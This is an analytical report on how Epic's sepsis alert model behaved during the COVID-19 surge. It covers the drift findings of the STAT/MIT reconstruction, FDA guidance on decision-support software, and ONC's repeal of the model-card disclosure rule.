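A good analyst could, in principle, have worked out the model's coefficients. Each patient's score and inputs give one equation in those unknowns. If a patient's score goes from 2 to 3 when a nurse enters a fever and nothing else changes, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0309, so a fever multiplies them by about 1.5. With 100 inputs, 101 sufficiently different patients would be enough to solve for all the coefficients and the intercept.

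In practice it would take many more. The analyst would have to know how the software codes each input, for example how long an antibiotic order counts after the last dose. If the software rounds scores to whole numbers, a stored 2 could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. The hospital's licence might also forbid the exercise.

The most useful breakdown of the alerts would have been by COVID-19 test result, and it didn't require the model's coefficients. A hospital could have used it to see how many of the new alerts came from patients with the virus. It could then have read some of those patients' charts to check whether they had sepsis, which even a complete list of coefficients would not have shown.

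### A public rule on the same wards

The SIRS criteria, which require any two of four abnormal signs, are a useful comparison because they are fully public. In the Michigan sample of COVID-19 patients, 74% met them in their first two days and would have set off a SIRS alert.

The rise in total alerts would have depended on how often patients without COVID-19 met the criteria. The table uses the census of the 24 hospitals and assumes, as before, that 2,000 of the 6,634 patients in the week of day 21 had COVID-19. It also assumes that 74% of those 2,000 met the criteria on any given day.

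| Share of other patients who meet the criteria each day | Alerts a day, week of day −21 | Alerts a day, week of day 21 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,016 | 1,943 | +91% |
| 15% | 1,524 | 2,175 | +43% |
| 25% | 2,540 | 2,639 | +4% |

In the first row, the public rule starts near v1's 953 alerts a day and ends far above v1's 1,363. The 74% figure may be too high for a whole hospital stay because some patients improve. But even if only half of the COVID-19 patients met the criteria each day, the first row would end at 1,463.

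In the last row, the count hardly changes because the rule was already going off so often. Isbell's remark that nearly everybody at Saint Louis set off the SIRS alert suggests this case is more realistic for some hospitals. A 4% rise would look stable on a control chart, although staff would be answering nearly twice as many alerts as v1 produced.

There is also some direct evidence from a rule of this kind, a children's emergency alert that relied on the SIRS criteria. Yan and colleagues found that it gave false alarms about twice as often in children with COVID-19 as in other children.

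So publishing v1's formula would not have prevented the surge. But a public rule makes such a problem easier to understand and address. Anyone could have worked out in March 2020 that a patient with a temperature of 38.5 °C and a heart rate of 100 would set off a SIRS alert, whatever the cause. A hospital that ran its own SIRS alert could also have rewritten it quickly, for instance to require an abnormal white-cell count in patients with COVID-19. The hospital would have had to test whether the new version caught enough bacterial sepsis.

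### The reconstruction by STAT and MIT

In 2022, journalists at STAT and researchers at MIT tried to find out how the performance of models like Epic's changes over time. They could not obtain Epic's model, so they built substitutes from its published list of inputs. Their technical supplement, *AI Gone Astray*, describes the method.

The data came from about 50,000 patients in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. The models used 24 hours of a patient's data to predict whether sepsis, by the Sepsis-3 definition, would begin six hours later. One type was a logistic regression, and the other was a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in order and carries information forward from each to the next. The researchers trained both on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on other patients from those years and from three later periods.

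They repeated this with the inputs of another company, Dascena, which used only six vital signs and age. They also retrained the Epic-style models without diagnosis codes, because the hospital had switched coding systems in October 2015. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

| Model and inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, Epic's list | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
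| Network, Epic's list without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's list | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's list without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Network, vital signs and age | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Logistic regression, vital signs and age | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The network's AUROC fell by 0.204 with diagnosis codes, leaving it barely better than guessing, and by 0.045 without them. The codes therefore account for nearly four-fifths of the decline. The network had learned from the old codes and could not use the new ones. The codes also added little when the researchers trained and tested the network on all years together, with an AUROC of 0.787 with them and 0.783 without.

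The logistic regression resembles v1 more closely. Its decline was 0.080 with the codes and 0.082 without them, so the codes do not explain it. One possible cause is the change in microbiology sampling, which clinicians linked in interviews to the hospital's recent acquisitions and partnerships.

MIT News quotes STAT's conclusion that subtle shifts in data can cause the accuracy of popular algorithms "to plummet over time". That is a fair description of the network but too strong for the logistic regression, whose AUROC fell by less than half as much over a decade.

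None of these figures measures Epic's model. The researchers chose their own weights, could not match some of Epic's inputs, such as its categories of medicines, and studied only intensive care. They also never retrained the models, as a hospital or vendor might have done, and their data end before COVID-19.

The results could mislead someone preparing for a pandemic. The models that used only vital signs and age held up best through 2019, probably because a heart rate means much the same after a change of coding system. But a new virus that causes fever and fast breathing changes vital signs, so these models might have been among the worst affected in 2020.

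### Epic's response

Epic did not answer Fierce Healthcare's or Jercich's questions about the surge, so their articles don't record what, if anything, the company told its customers in spring 2020. Epic's known statements are about Michigan's test of v1, which used pre-pandemic data.

According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had not calibrated the model to their patients, had defined sepsis differently from Epic, and had not acknowledged two published studies of the model's performance. The objection about definitions is reasonable, but Epic's definition made the model's performance look better because it dated sepsis to when a clinician intervened.

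Epic also told Pew that more than 2,300 hospitals and 48,000 clinics had "access and transparency into Epic's models and supporting documentation", so customers may have seen much more than the public. Isbell, for example, knew the model's inputs well enough to be surprised that lactate was missing. In that statement, Epic did not say whether the documentation included the coefficients. If it did, Michigan could have worked out which inputs were driving its alerts, but researchers elsewhere could not have checked the answer.

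The same statement describes Epic's models as "continually improved". This is hard to accept for v1, because its coefficients stayed fixed and its successor came out two years after the surge.

When Epic overhauled the model, a spokesperson said that customers could already tailor it to their own practice, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. *Beyond One-Time Validation*, however, reports that hospitals could set the alert threshold but had little means of fitting the model to their patients. Both accounts can be right if "tailor" means choosing thresholds, wards and recipients, since none of those settings changes how much weight the model gives to a fever.

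### Whether a sepsis alert is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To be excluded, the software must support clinicians' judgment rather than direct it, let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, and use ordinary medical information, not images or continuous signals.

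By April 2020, the FDA had explained how it interpreted these conditions only in draft guidance, most recently in September 2019. It issued final guidance in September 2022 and replaced it in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Under current FDA guidance, sepsis alerts are devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and then alerts a clinician. Such software is a device because it provides a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The FDA assumes that clinicians in a hurry can't examine the reasoning behind a recommendation and tend to rely on it too much.

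A vendor would have a weak defence if it said that its score only estimates a risk and diagnoses nothing, as another of the officials' examples shows. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates a patient's general risk of future heart trouble from ordinary chart data, but it still oversees the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis score that staff must act on within hours is much closer to the second case.

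The guidance does not name Epic's model and is not legally binding. It describes the FDA's current thinking but does not establish whether the agency will act on it. Some companies have obtained FDA authorization for their sepsis tools. Prenosis received it on 2 April 2024, according to MedTech Dive, and its chief executive said the company had decided to seek clearance before the FDA set out that requirement. The FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software on 30 April 2026 as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market.

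Regulating the model as a medical device would have done little to prevent the surge in alerts, because a reviewer in 2019 would have seen results only from patients without COVID-19. The review might have exposed v1's weak accuracy before hundreds of hospitals installed it, but even a more accurate model could have produced a surge in alerts in April 2020.

For software that vendors do not want classified as a device, FDA's guidance recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the general method, the underlying data and the validation results, "whether or not it is proprietary". It does not require vendors to publish coefficients. The recommended account would give hospitals better evidence, but without the coefficients they still could not trace a rise in alerts to fever or antibiotics.

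### The disclosure rule and its repeal

A second agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets rules for the records software that contains these models and certifies it. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

ONC (2024) added requirements for predictive tools in certified software. From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 facts about each tool they supplied, a set often called a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the vendor will maintain and monitor it. Vendors also had to manage the risks of their tools.

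ONC has now repealed both requirements. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out in October 2026. The rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven others, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. An earlier proposal would have removed 34, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so vendors still have to provide the cards until then.

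ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings at $108 million a year. That estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

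Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, rather than bedside clinicians. Those staff need the information before a tool goes live and again when something goes wrong. This seems right for the sepsis model, since Michigan's committee might have read about its training data, while a nurse with eight alerts to answer would not have.

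The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of electronic health record software, reacted cautiously. In its statement on the day of the release, it welcomed several changes but did not mention the cards.

A model card for v1 would have helped only a little in April 2020. It would have shown that Epic trained the model on data from three health systems before COVID-19 existed, which the committee could have guessed. It would also have given Epic's accuracy figures, which were higher than those Michigan later measured. The maintenance plan might have been the most useful part, because a hospital could have learned from it whether Epic intended to check the model after a sudden change or leave that to its customers.

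ONC's argument about the FDA is stronger for sepsis alerts than for many other tools, because the FDA counts these alerts as devices. But the argument depends on the FDA enforcing nonbinding guidance.

### Vendor, hospital or regulator

Epic was best placed to repair v1 because it had the coefficients and was the only party with customers across the country. Four weeks of sepsis cases from Michigan alone, about 220, would have been too few to retrain a model, but a hundred hospitals with a quarter as many cases each would have collected about 5,500. The hospitals would have had to share patients' records with Epic and agree on a definition of sepsis in the middle of a pandemic, so a refitted model would probably have arrived after the first wave. Epic could have issued a warning much sooner if hospitals had sent it their daily alert counts. In early April, it could have told all of them that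 alerts were rising nearly everywhere.

The case for hospital responsibility is that only the hospital sees the whole situation. It sets the threshold, decides who receives the alert, and knows how many nurses are off sick. It can also act within hours. *Beyond One-Time Validation* likewise has the hospital, alone or with the manufacturer, check the model's performance, but it leaves repairs to the manufacturer because a hospital can stop using a model but has neither the technical access nor the regulatory standing to change it.

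Two of the four people who wrote that proposal work full-time for a company that makes such devices, and a third also has a post there, so they have an interest in how regulators treat updates. They also write that COVID-19 changed the sepsis model's predictive performance, but nobody has measured this. The division of labour still makes sense, though it is weakest for hospitals without analysts, which can neither check the model nor judge what the vendor says about it.

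Regulators could help those hospitals most, because one agency can demand information that a small hospital cannot obtain. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot that uses AI in deciding whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The public learned this because the government had kept records and a lawsuit forced their release. If an agency had collected weekly alert counts from hospitals in 2020, other hospitals could have learned of the surge in alerts long before the Michigan letter appeared in July 2021.

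Regulation can also slow repairs to a model. If every change to a certified model needs a new review, a vendor may leave a poor one in place during an emergency. *Beyond One-Time Validation* suggests that regulators in the US and the EU may allow limited retuning without a new certification, but the rules were still developing when the paper appeared in 2024.

The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, wants liability laws to change so that developers have "skin in the game". This might push vendors to test their models more carefully. Such laws would have been hard to apply to the events of 2020, though, because a patient would have had to show that a false or missing alert caused an injury. No outcomes have been published for the flagged patients, so nobody can yet say how many such injuries there were, if any.

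From 28 December, hospitals that want the information on the model cards will have to negotiate for it. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items into their contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large academic center may manage that, but a small rural hospital that buys its records system from Epic has much less bargaining power and is also the least able to test the model itself.
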